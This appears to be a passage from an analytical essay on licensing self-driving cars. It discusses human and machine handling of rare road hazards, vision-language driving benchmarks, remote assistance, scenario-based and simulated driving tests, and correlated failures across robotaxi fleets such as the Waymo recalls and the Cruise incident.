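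This figure covers only encounters that ended in a police-reported crash. Americans drove about 12 trillion miles in those four years, or roughly 60 million miles for each recorded debris crash. Drivers meet debris far more often. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes and found them in about 0.03% of the miles. Debris, a category that also includes animals and flooded roads, was one of the largest groups in the dataset they built from such scenes. If it made up a tenth of those miles, a driver would meet some about every 30,000 miles, and about one encounter in 2,000 would end in a police-reported crash.

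This estimate is crude because it combines Waymo's routes with crashes from the whole country, and many small crashes never reach the police. But even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, people get past more than 99% of these things. So Koopman is mostly right about people, although they start slowly and sometimes choose the worst option.

### How machines cope with unfamiliar images

A car has to recognise what is in front of it before it can apply any common sense. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and image-recognition networks on the same pictures with lowered contrast, added noise or other distortions. People did better on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but remained poor on others, and training on one kind of visual noise did not help with another kind.

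By 2021, much of this gap had closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, the same group compared networks with 90 people over about 85,000 trials. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets of distorted images. They still made different mistakes from people, which matters for driving because other road users allow for human mistakes.

Ollikka and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people were excellent at recognising objects in odd positions, while most neural networks were not. Most general models that handle both images and text were brittle too, although Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks. A driver who glimpses a mattress tumbling through the air is in a situation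 much closer to the brief viewing than to the long one.

Machines can now recognise some unfamiliar things, but it is harder to show that they act correctly on what they recognise.

### Driving models that reason in words

Several research groups are now trying to give driving systems something like general knowledge by taking vision-language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text and images, and training them to output a path for the car. This approach is the most direct attempt to make P3 true. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, considers such models particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes because they combine broad world knowledge with step-by-step reasoning.

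Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, tested the idea on 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from the logs of the robotaxi developer Motional in four American cities. They chose only clips in which something unusual had made the car brake, yield, stop or change lanes. They asked models questions about the clips, including which driving decision was right and whether an alternative action would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

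General knowledge alone was a weak guide to driving, and training on clips of unusual driving helped a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training for the task, chose the right driving decision 54.9% of the time. It answered 38.3% of the questions about alternative actions correctly, when random guessing among the three labels would get a third right. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, improved from 53.6% to 70.0% on driving decisions and from 44.7% to 81.6% on alternative actions after training on the clips.

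The answer key deserves some caution because Gemini drafted the labels, which trained people then corrected. Gemini also had access to what the car did next, and reviewers agreed with about 85% of its decisions and 76% of its judgements about alternatives. Those rates measure something different from the test scores, but they suggest that the model is much better at explaining a decision than at making one. General models change within months, so newer ones may well do better.

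Huang and colleagues also trained models to plan the next five seconds of driving. Their score, out of 100, is

score = C × D × (0.3 × P + 0.2 × S + 0.5 × H),

where C stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, D for staying on the drivable area, P for progress, S for smoothness and H for similarity to what the recorded driver did. Because C and D multiply everything else, an unsafe path loses most of its score however smooth it is. A model trained only on recorded paths scored 64.98. The same model scored 73.09 when its training also included explanations of the scene, the decision and the alternatives.

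The model did not have to produce explanations while driving. A version that wrote out its reasoning first scored slightly lower (70.23 against 70.91 for the matching model) and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. In the mattress example, a car that reasoned for 1.7 seconds before braking would reach the mattress at about 60 mph, faster than the surprised person. Reasoning in words is much better suited to situations that allow more time, such as coming across a broken-down lorry.

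A model trained on NAVSIM, a dataset of mostly ordinary driving, scored 52.63 on the unusual clips, 12 points below the same design trained on the unusual clips. Different sensors may explain some of that gap. When Huang and colleagues capped roadworks at 20% of the training clips, the best score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The cap also shrank the training set, so they could not tell whether the score fell because the clips were less varied or because there were fewer of them. Either way, these models get better at unusual scenes largely by seeing more of them, whereas most people deal with the mattress the first time they see one.

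Results on Waymo's dataset are more mixed about whether reasoning in words helps. Xu and colleagues had trained raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model earns the score of the rated path it stays close to, and it still gets 4 if it is far from all three. The best model they describe reasons in words and scored 7.99. Two others that reason in words scored 7.56 and 7.74, while two that don't scored 7.72 and 7.78, and a small, simple one scored 7.54. An average near 8 can also hide bad failures, since a model would get about that if it scored 8.4 on nine scenes out of ten and was far from any acceptable path on the tenth.

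These benchmarks use "long-tail" loosely. A scene that takes up 0.03% of miles fills about three miles in every 10,000, a distance many people drive in a year. An event that happens once in 10 million miles is thousands of times rarer. Researchers also found the scenes by searching for kinds they had already listed, which tends to miss kinds that nobody expects.

Both sets of scores are also open-loop. Researchers compare the path the model proposes with the recording, so the car never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports tests in which it does, using a simulator with 220 scenarios across 12 towns, including roadworks, accidents ahead and pedestrians stepping out. However, this evaluation included no driving on real roads, and the developers did not try to make the model run fast.

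### Reacting faster, paying attention and stopping

A developer can reply that a machine does not need human common sense if it has other advantages, and the case for quick reactions is strong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

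Waymo's own calculation puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, so it leaves out whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph outside a school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby and a double-parked car blocking the view. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into how the car was meant to behave near schools, particularly at drop-off and pick-up times. Many human drivers would have gone faster. But as with the mattress, the car responded very well once the child appeared, and it is still unclear whether it should have expected her.

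Constant attention also matters a great deal. *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015) summarises an NHTSA study of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators assigned the last failure before the crash to a driver in 94% of cases, and in about 41% of those the driver had failed to notice something, often through distraction. The last failure is not the whole cause of a crash, but a machine that is never distracted by a phone avoids a large group of human errors, even if it adds some of its own.

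Stopping when unsure is not always safe. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* puts the number of frozen cars in the hundreds and says some blocked emergency vehicles. It also describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. Human drivers take turns at a dead traffic light. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane because of a mattress may be hit from behind.

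A machine can stop when unsure only if it detects that it is unsure. Koopman calls machine learning "notoriously bad" at this. The technology has advanced since he made that remark in 2020, but a system that mistakes a loose mattress for part of a car still has no reason to slow down.

### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies also employ people to answer questions from stuck cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive more than four million miles a week. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the agents advise but do not steer, and that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. Futurism reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told senators that the car remains in charge of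 the driving and that an agent's answer is "just one additional input".

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo with nobody inside that approached a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

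The incident is awkward for both sides. Any learner could have answered the question by looking, which is good evidence that the software lacked something examiners take for granted in people. But the software stopped and flagged its doubt, and a person made the mistake that sent it past the bus. People have the common sense to know what a school bus with flashing lights means, but many drive past it anyway. Five other vehicles also passed this bus, four of them while the Waymo was standing still, and School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put such violations at about 39.3 million a year.

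Whether Waymo's cars do better than people around school buses is unclear. Waymo says they do, and that they handle thousands of such encounters every week. Koopman roughly calculates that they may break the rule about ten times as often as people. He suspects that end-to-end machine learning struggles with rare situations that have their own rules. A stop sign on a bus means something different from a stop sign on a post, which a human learner can pick up from one sentence in a handbook. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA opened a new query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query is not a finding that the update failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

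Critics can argue that Waymo's software lacks common sense because it needs human help when it cannot judge a situation. Waymo requires the agents who provide that help to hold driving licences and checks their driving history, so the software is relying on the judgement of people whom examiners already trust. Defenders can reply that asking for help is mature behaviour. Human drivers phone a friend, ask a passenger or wait for a police officer to wave them through, and nobody concludes that they should not have a licence.

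Much depends on how often the cars ask remote agents for help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and all of them refused to say. Waymo's staffing figures are consistent with very different rates. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If they did nothing but answer questions, at 30 seconds each, they could handle about one for every three miles the fleet drives. The same number of agents could also be answering only one every thousand miles.

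A robotaxi that relies on remote help is a combination of software, staff and a data connection. A developer who compares it with a newly licensed teenager should therefore assess all three together, including the chance that a staff member gives a wrong answer or the connection drops. The comparison might still favour the robotaxi, since most teenagers don't have a vetted adult to consult whenever they are puzzled.

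Remote assistance does not help with the mattress. An agent can look at pictures of a broken-down lorry and suggest a way round because the lorry is not moving. At 65 mph with a two-second gap, the car will reach the mattress before the agent has read the question. For events that fast, the software can use only what it learned beforehand, so a developer who relies on P3 has to show that this is enough.

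## Driving tests designed for automated vehicles

Officials and researchers have run or designed several driving tests for automated vehicles since 2012. Most of them did not think that a pass would settle whether the software had learned enough to drive, although some people who use the licensing argument conclude that a road test is enough.

### Nevada's test of Google's car

On 1 May 2012, two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles sat in the back of a Toyota Prius in Las Vegas while Google's software drove. Two Google engineers sat in front, one behind the wheel in case anything went wrong. Nevada announced almost immediately that the car had passed. The journalist Mark Harris later obtained the examiners' log under freedom of information law and described it in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*.

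For each common situation listed on a form, the examiners marked whether the car drove itself, needed some help or handed over completely. Over 22 km, the car got through four-way stops near the Strip, merged onto a freeway and stopped for pedestrians. It also coped with two unplanned events, a cyclist who weaved in front of it and a pedestrian who ran across the street. But where roadworks partly blocked a road, the car switched between automatic and manual modes and then braked to a halt, and the engineer had to take over. A learner driver would have failed if the examiner had to take the wheel. One examiner also noted that the car needed help with some turns.

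Google had mapped the area beforehand, chosen the route, and set limits on the roads and weather the car could encounter. The car did not attempt roundabouts, railway crossings, unpaved roads or school zones. Bruce Breslow, who ran the department and was one of the examiners, defended this in an email to colleagues: "We can't fail an applicant for not being able to navigate a traffic circle" if the applicant says the vehicle can't do it yet.

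Breslow's argument was reasonable, since the same idea underlies an operational design domain. But this approach works only if something keeps the car within the limits. Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could drive safely at roundabouts and had handled rain well in California, and the examiners had only the company's word for both claims.

After a second drive in Carson City, a committee approved the licence, and the car had its number plates three days after the Las Vegas test. The licence allowed Google to test the car, not to carry the public with nobody at the wheel, so Nevada's test is a weak precedent for the claim that a road test is enough.

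### Whether graduated licensing carries over

In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argued that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test. Manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their vehicles will differ in ability, as people do. They also wanted the test to cover the recognition of visual patterns such as a fallen power line or a flooded road. No American state tests this in people, presumably because every human applicant is good at it.

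An examiner would also have to decide how to mark a car that breaks the law sensibly. Merging at the speed limit into much faster traffic is legal but dangerous. By 2015, Google was changing its software so that its cars cut corners, edged into junctions and crossed double yellow lines, as people do. Sivak and Schoettle asked whether a vehicle should pass by obeying the law or by disobeying it, but left the question open. A human examiner can judge such cases as they arise, but whoever writes an automatic scoring rule has to decide them in advance.

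They rejected graduated licensing for machines, with one exception. Graduated schemes assume that easy driving prepares people for harder driving. For example, a novice who no longer has to think about steering has more attention for other tasks, but software doesn't have this shortage of attention. Driving by day doesn't improve a vehicle's performance at night, since night driving needs sensors that work in low light. In their view, a vehicle's equipment and programming either can handle a situation or can't, and practice in easier conditions won't change that. The exception is for vehicles that their manufacturer restricts to certain conditions, such as daylight and roads without snow. These vehicles could take a test for those conditions, receive a provisional licence, and take the unrestricted test after an upgrade.

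The claim that an automated vehicle either has an ability or lacks it is convincing for sensors, since driving in daylight does not improve a camera's ability to see in the dark. It is less convincing for learned software, whose abilities come in degrees. The worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 requires a stop sign to be detected in 95% of frames, so a component that meets the requirement can still miss the sign in 5% of them. Fleets also gain from experience indirectly, when data collected on the road is used to improve the software.

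Sivak and Schoettle gave less weight to the other benefit of graduated licensing, which is keeping novices out of risky situations. This benefit applies readily to automated vehicles, because a restricted first stage limits the harm a vehicle can do while its developer and the regulator collect evidence about it, even if the vehicle learns nothing.

### A Dutch licence for the car

In 2018, the Dutch infrastructure minister, Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, promised a legal framework for automated driving that she likened to a driving licence "for the car itself". Slides from the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, describe the legal stages leading to such a licence. In the first, a human in the vehicle is the legal driver, and in the second, a human outside it is. With a vehicle driving licence, the system becomes the legal driver and no human is part of the safety case.

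Two RDW officials described the plan in 2020 in an interview, Compact's *Self-driving vehicles*. It had four parts:

1. In a simulation, examiners compare the system's knowledge and skills with those of an average human driver.
2. On a closed track, they check that hardware and software work together, and that some of the simulated results hold up.
3. The vehicle takes a driving exam on public roads.
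4. Once it is in service, the authority monitors it for unsafe updates and hacking, and can recheck it or ban it from public roads.

Manufacturers could then extend a licence step by step to more kinds of road. The Dutch driving-test organisation, CBR, worked on the exam with RDW. According to AutoRAI, CBR's research manager, René Claesen, said that examiners would still test whether the driver drives well, but the driver would be the car. Pitane Blue reported that the partners would start with a very simple vehicle that covers a few kilometres on a fixed route.

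The road exam is the part that resembles a human test, and RDW's officials put two stages before it and one after it. The last stage addresses software updates, which can change how a vehicle drives overnight, a problem that hardly arises in human licensing.

The two officials expected it to take a decade or more before fully autonomous vehicles could use all Dutch roads. By 2026, RDW had approved a Tesla driver-assistance system after examining it for more than a year and a half. That approval relied on strict monitoring of the human driver, so it is far from a licence for the car itself. It does reflect the European practice of approving vehicles in advance, which suits the idea of licensing cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards.

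### Set scenarios at several levels of risk

In October 2024, Henry Liu, who runs the Mcity test track at the University of Michigan, called for a driver's test for self-driving vehicles in the United States. Federal guidelines were then voluntary and included no driving test, according to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*. Liu told reporters that a basic competency test should be "small cake" for any company confident enough to deploy on a large scale, and that passing it would reduce resistance from cities. He proposed the test as a minimum and acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes (Fortune, 2024).

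His group has since published the two-part method in detail. In the Behavioral Competency Test, which the group called the Driver Licensing Test in 2025, the vehicle faces set scenarios. In the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives through simulated traffic so that testers can estimate how often it would crash. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, treat the vehicle as a black box in both tests, so they need no access to its software.

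The scenarios include a car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and a left turn across oncoming traffic. The vehicle gets no warning of these events, whereas British examiners warn learners before testing their emergency stop. For the cut-in, the testers vary the gap and the speed difference between the two vehicles. They calculate how hard the automated vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compare this with the braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case counts as high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99% of the recorded human drivers used. The testers leave out trivially easy cases and those where a crash is unavoidable. They run each remaining case three times, and a single collision fails the vehicle.

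Testers can't run every combination of gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They give each case a risk value, and a pass covers similar cases within a radius of one divided by that value. If a hard case has four times the risk value of an easy one, its radius is a quarter as large. With two quantities to vary, a pass then covers a sixteenth of the area, so testers need many more hard cases than easy ones. They add cases until passing all of them would give 95% confidence that the vehicle has the skill.

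That figure is reliable only if the assumption about similar cases holds. The assumption is natural for people, since a driver who can stop for a car 20 metres ahead can stop for one at 21. But software can have faults that appear only in one narrow arrangement of vehicles, and the group later found one using its own simulation.

The group tried the method on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of a free driving system that many researchers use. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that it passed 6 of 14 scenarios. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, also reported that it passed 6 of 14, but only four of the six were the same.

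| Scenario | 2025: cases failed | 2026: runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Following a car | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71% |
| Other car turns left across the vehicle's path | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Vehicle turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 3% |
| Other car turns right into the vehicle's path | 39 of 72 | 3% |
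| Vehicle turns right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Vehicle joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 7% |
| Other car joins the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 46% |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0 of 40 | 0% |

The columns count slightly different things, because a case fails if any of its three runs ends in a collision. This difference can't explain why Autoware passed the left turn across traffic in one year and failed it the next. The group changed how it selected cases in between, and the software or the simulator may have changed too. Whatever the cause, a regulator who relied on the list of passes would have drawn different conclusions about cut-ins, left turns and roundabouts from two versions of the same test.

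Some of the failures were basic. In a 2025 case that the testers rated low-risk, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead. Autoware braked late, never harder than 2.5 metres per second squared, and hit the pedestrian. The 2026 version of the test also grades how cautious the vehicle is, and in 81% of runs Autoware overreacted to cars cutting in.

The group also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a system that requires a human to be ready to take over. On the Mcity track, low robotic platforms carried a dummy car across the Tesla's path in one scenario and a dummy child in the other. The Tesla passed all five cases in each scenario, whereas Autoware had collided in more than half of its simulated runs in both. But a system that crashed in one in ten such encounters would still pass all ten cases about 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues present the track runs as a demonstration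 that the method works with real cars, and ten runs are too few to show much more.

Liu and colleagues give one reason to test ordinary skills: research found no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour before over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes. This is a good reason to have such a test, but unusual conditions still matter because they make up so little of driving. If they made up 1% of miles and 10% of crashes, they would be about 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones.

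### Making dangerous events more frequent

The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to find failures that nobody wrote a scenario for. The vehicle drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, which has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and other traffic that behaves differently on every lap. The simulation has to include dangerous drivers, who are rare in real traffic. Michigan's human drivers crash about three times per million miles, so a simulation that only copied real traffic would have to run for a very long time to produce a crash.

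The testers get round this with importance sampling, a statistical method that makes rare events more frequent and then counts each one for less. Suppose another driver runs a red light into the vehicle's path on one real lap in 100,000, and the software crashes in a fifth of those encounters. The true rate from this cause is then 2 crashes per million laps. The table compares an ordinary simulation with one in which red-light running is 1,000 times more common.

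| | Ordinary traffic | Boosted traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a red-light runner per lap | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected encounters | 0.1 | 100 |
| Expected crashes | 0.02 | 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Estimated crashes per lap | 0, about 98% of the time | 20 × 1/1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 in a million |

The weight is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation, here 1/100,000 divided by 1/100. The boosted simulation gives the right answer from 10,000 laps, while ordinary traffic would need about 10 million laps to produce the same 20 crashes. Laps without a red-light runner are slightly less common than in reality (99% instead of 99.999%), so a crash on one of those counts as about 1.01 crashes. In general,

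estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum over all n laps of W × C,

where C is 1 if the lap ended in a crash and 0 if it did not, and W is the lap's weight. Simulated drivers make many choices in a lap, so W is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the simulator boosts two independent events on the same lap by 1,000 each, a crash on that lap counts as a millionth of a crash.

At each moment, the simulator works out which nearby vehicle is most dangerous to the one under test. It scores each move another vehicle could make by multiplying the probability that a real driver would make that move by the probability that the move would cause a crash. It then changes the behaviour of only the highest-scoring vehicle. In the 2025 version, the testers multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a maximum of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere.

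The dangerous drivers come from a simple model of human error. Drivers in standard traffic models never crash, so the group gave each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest road users. These lapses alone cause red-light running, bad merges and unsafe turns. The group then adjusted the error rate until the simulated crashes resembled real ones in type and location. Before any boosting, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

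Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The difference is so large that moderate errors in the traffic model would not change the conclusion that Autoware crashes far more often than human drivers.

The simulation also revealed faults that the set scenarios had missed. When another car edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in one particular arrangement, so a scenario test could easily miss it. Such a fault should not occur if the assumption about similar cases holds. Autoware's developers fixed it after the group reported it. In another case, the vehicle stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

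### Events the traffic model does not contain

Liu and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. This applies to the simulated traffic, and not necessarily to real roads. If the model gives an event a probability of zero, the event never occurs in the simulation, however much the simulator boosts rare events.

Suppose that on the real road a mattress also falls off a car once every 100,000 laps, and the software crashes in half of those encounters. The true rate is then 7 crashes per million laps, 2 from red lights and 5 from mattresses. The simulation still returns 2 because it doesn't include mattresses. Running more simulated laps narrows the margin of error around 2, which makes the result look better established without bringing it any closer to 7.

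Every danger in this model comes from a road user who overlooks something. That covers a large share of real crashes, but not loose loads, a landslide, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The model's match with Michigan's crash records doesn't resolve this problem, because it covers the frequency, location, and configuration of crashes, which a model can get right with the wrong causes.

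The simulator estimates how dangerous a move is by using a model of human driving in place of the vehicle under test. It will therefore give a low danger score to situations that people find easy and the software finds hard. Even though the simulator includes these situations, the vehicle will meet them only about as often as it would in real traffic. These situations matter most to the objection about common sense.

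The testers also fed Autoware the exact position of every road user, so it never had to recognise anything. The crash rate of one in 330 miles therefore reflects only its decisions, and the test would not penalise a vehicle for mistaking a flapping mattress for part of a car. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest adding realistic simulated sensor data. The 2025 version also left out runs in which the vehicle got stuck. That is reasonable for a crash rate, but it means the test doesn't measure how often cars freeze and block the street, as they did in San Francisco.

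Testers can extend the model, for example by adding falling loads with a rough initial frequency taken from road debris records. Each addition improves the test, and a simulator can repeat a falling mattress thousands of times, far more often than any fleet would meet one. But someone first has to think of each event and estimate its probability. To show that a pass is enough, testers would need to know that their model leaves out nothing important, which is the same completeness problem that developers have with training data. This is a problem for the licensing argument because its defenders turned to a driving test partly to avoid having to prove completeness.

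## Failures shared by a whole fleet

Wrongly passing a 17-year-old puts one bad driver on the roads, but a mistaken approval of driving software has a bigger consequence. Thousands of vehicles can run the approved version, and any fault the test missed is in all of them. This is another weak point in P3, the premise that what makes licensing reasonable for people also holds for machines.

Suppose 10% of people who pass the driving test are unfit to drive. If 4,000 people pass, about 400 will be unfit, and the number will almost certainly fall between 340 and 460. If an equally reliable regulator approves one software version for 4,000 vehicles, there is a 90% chance that all of them are fit and a 10% chance that none is. The expected number of unfit drivers is 400 in both cases, but the fleet's result depends on a single decision instead of 4,000 separate ones.

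Correlated failure is the same error made by many vehicles because they share software, maps or services. It can happen in three ways:

- In a repeated failure, many vehicles have the same flaw and meet its trigger separately, on different days and streets.
- In a simultaneous failure, one event triggers the flaw in many vehicles at once. The event could be a storm, or a faulty map sent to every car overnight.
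- In a service failure, the vehicles lose something they all depend on, such as a phone network, or have to queue for it.

### The same average and a very different worst day

Crashes in a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 vehicles could come from two sources. With the first, each vehicle has its own small chance of an error every day. With the second, almost every day is safe, but once in 1,000 days something triggers a flaw that all the vehicles share.

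| | Independent errors | Shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a trigger on a given day | Does not apply | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a given vehicle crashes | 1 in 100,000 every day | 1 in 100 on a trigger day, otherwise 0 |
| Expected crashes per day | 4,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.04 | 4,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 |
| Expected crashes per year | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Chance of a year with no crashes | About 1 in 2 million | 69% |
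| Chance of 20 or more crashes on a given day | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one such day in a year | Practically zero | 31% |

The two fleets have the same crash rate per mile. The fleet with independent errors has a crash every few weeks, and rarely two on the same day. The fleet with shared errors usually goes a year without a crash and then has about 40 in one day.

The spread of the daily total depends on the correlation between vehicles, written ρ, which is 0 if their crashes are unrelated and 1 if they always crash on the same days. For n vehicles that each crash with probability q on a given day,

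variance of the daily total = n × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

In the shared case ρ is only about 0.01, so an engineer comparing the records of any two cars would find almost no connection. But the term in square brackets rises from 1.4 for 40 cars to about 41 for 4,000, so a correlation that would go unnoticed in a pilot scheme can dominate the risk of a large fleet.

The two columns have the same total number of crashes, but 40 crashes in one afternoon have to share a city's fixed number of ambulances. The shared flaw also stays hidden for longer, because a developer has nothing to investigate during a year without crashes. Neither problem arises when a failure repeats one crash at a time, so the objection is mainly about failures that hit many vehicles together.

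### One flaw in every car

The repeated failure behind Waymo's school-bus recall began with a software release. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The older feature had not caused this before the release.

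Waymo listed 3,067 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. A manufacturer that recalls a badly made part often expects to find it in only some of its cars, but every copy of the same software has the same defect. For human drivers to fail in the same way, 3,067 of them would have to forget the same rule within a few weeks of each other. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, issued over seven weeks, and no collisions.

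One crash can be evidence about every vehicle in a fleet. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes this to software that misclassified the impact as a side collision.

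Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 700,000 miles in a lifetime would have a 0.7% to 7% chance of meeting such a situation, so a licensing authority can safely ignore the fault in any one applicant. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet such a situation every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Human drivers as a group meet them even more often, but they don't all respond in the same way.

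On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits. The car in the crash was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, but California DMV (2023) reasoned in its order that the car's behaviour raised concerns about the vehicles under the testing permit too. This reasoning makes sense for cars that share software, but not for people, since a ban on one driver is no evidence about how others drive.

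California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also lists misrepresentation of safety information among the legal grounds for the suspension. Officials had watched a video that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise had not told them that the car then moved again. The case therefore doesn't establish that the DMV would have suspended the permits over one crash alone. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension, and its recall covered all 950 copies of the software.

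### Many cars on the same day

In spring 2026 Waymo had something closer to a simultaneous failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human, and again estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

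Seven cars are less than 0.2% of that fleet, but 12 of the 13 events that Waymo dated fell on two days. If the 13 events had been scattered at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven falling on one day would be less than one in a million. The cars were probably responding to the same thing, such as a closure on a route that many of them use, although Waymo does not say so. The size of such a cluster depends on how many cars pass the trigger before somebody notices the problem.

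Waymo's service failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left nearly a third of the city without power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

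The wait in a queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive a minute, hardly any car waits. If 25 arrive a minute, 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next car to request help waits 15 minutes.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and some were ordinary traffic delays. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says staff had to fetch at least 63 cars.

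A driving test of one car would probably not have caught this failure. Each car sent a query and waited for a reply, as its designers intended. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars also got in each other's way. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that staff may have to free some robotaxis before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

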